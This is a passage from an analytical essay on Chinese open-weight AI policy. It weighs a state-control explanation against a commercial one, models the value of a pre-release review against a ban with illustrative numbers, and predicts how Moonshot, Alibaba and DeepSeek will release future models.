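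Webster and Schaefer could both be right, because requiring a review sacrifices much less of a model's value than a ban does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model is worth 10 to China and that there is a 3% chance that it causes harm of 200. Publishing immediately is then worth 10 − 0.03 × 200 = 4, and a ban is worth 0, so officials would not ban it. Now suppose a review catches half of the dangerous models, but the delay reduces the value of publication from 10 to 8. The model is published 98.5% of the time and the chance of harm falls to 1.5%, so the review is worth 0.985 × 8 − 0.015 × 200, or about 4.9, slightly more than publishing immediately. As the risk rises, officials who could run such a review should want one well before they want a ban. They would currently struggle to catch half of the dangerous models, which is a reason to build up testing first.

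Events so far support Webster better. The state acted in October without waiting for a catastrophe, as those who expect early intervention would predict, but it targeted technology transfer and left open releases almost untouched. A final catalogue without automatic licences for open releases would overturn this conclusion.

### What to expect from the next strong release

As long as licences are granted automatically, state control and commercial incentives both predict that a start-up short of chips will publish the weights of its next strong model. Officials encourage publication, and it brings the company users it lacks the chips to serve itself. Moonshot would also welcome the attention, since it plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to 南风窗. If it releases the weights of Kimi K3's successor, that would therefore be weak evidence for either explanation.

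Alibaba's next model is a better test. If Qwen takes a clear lead, the commercial explanation predicts that Alibaba will keep the best version to itself again or demand more from outside hosts. The state-control explanation predicts that Qwen will stay open for as long as the leadership praises openness. DeepSeek's new funding should let it buy or rent far more computing power, which weakens the commercial case for giving its best model away. If DeepSeek still releases that model under the same permissive licence as V4 Pro, the likelier reason would be official encouragement or Liang Wenfeng's convictions.

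If the ministry replaces automatic licences with a real review, the state-control explanation predicts that every developer will hold back its weights until it has permission, including start-ups that lose users by waiting. The commercial explanation predicts that companies will look for ways around the rule. They might rush out models before it takes effect, or build several with just under 2 trillion parameters.

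Unlike a company driven by state control or commercial incentives, a company acting on its own safety judgement would hold back a dangerous model without being asked by officials or customers, restrict paid access as well as the weights, and leave the release date open until the tests were finished. Zhipu's delay in August fit only part of this description.
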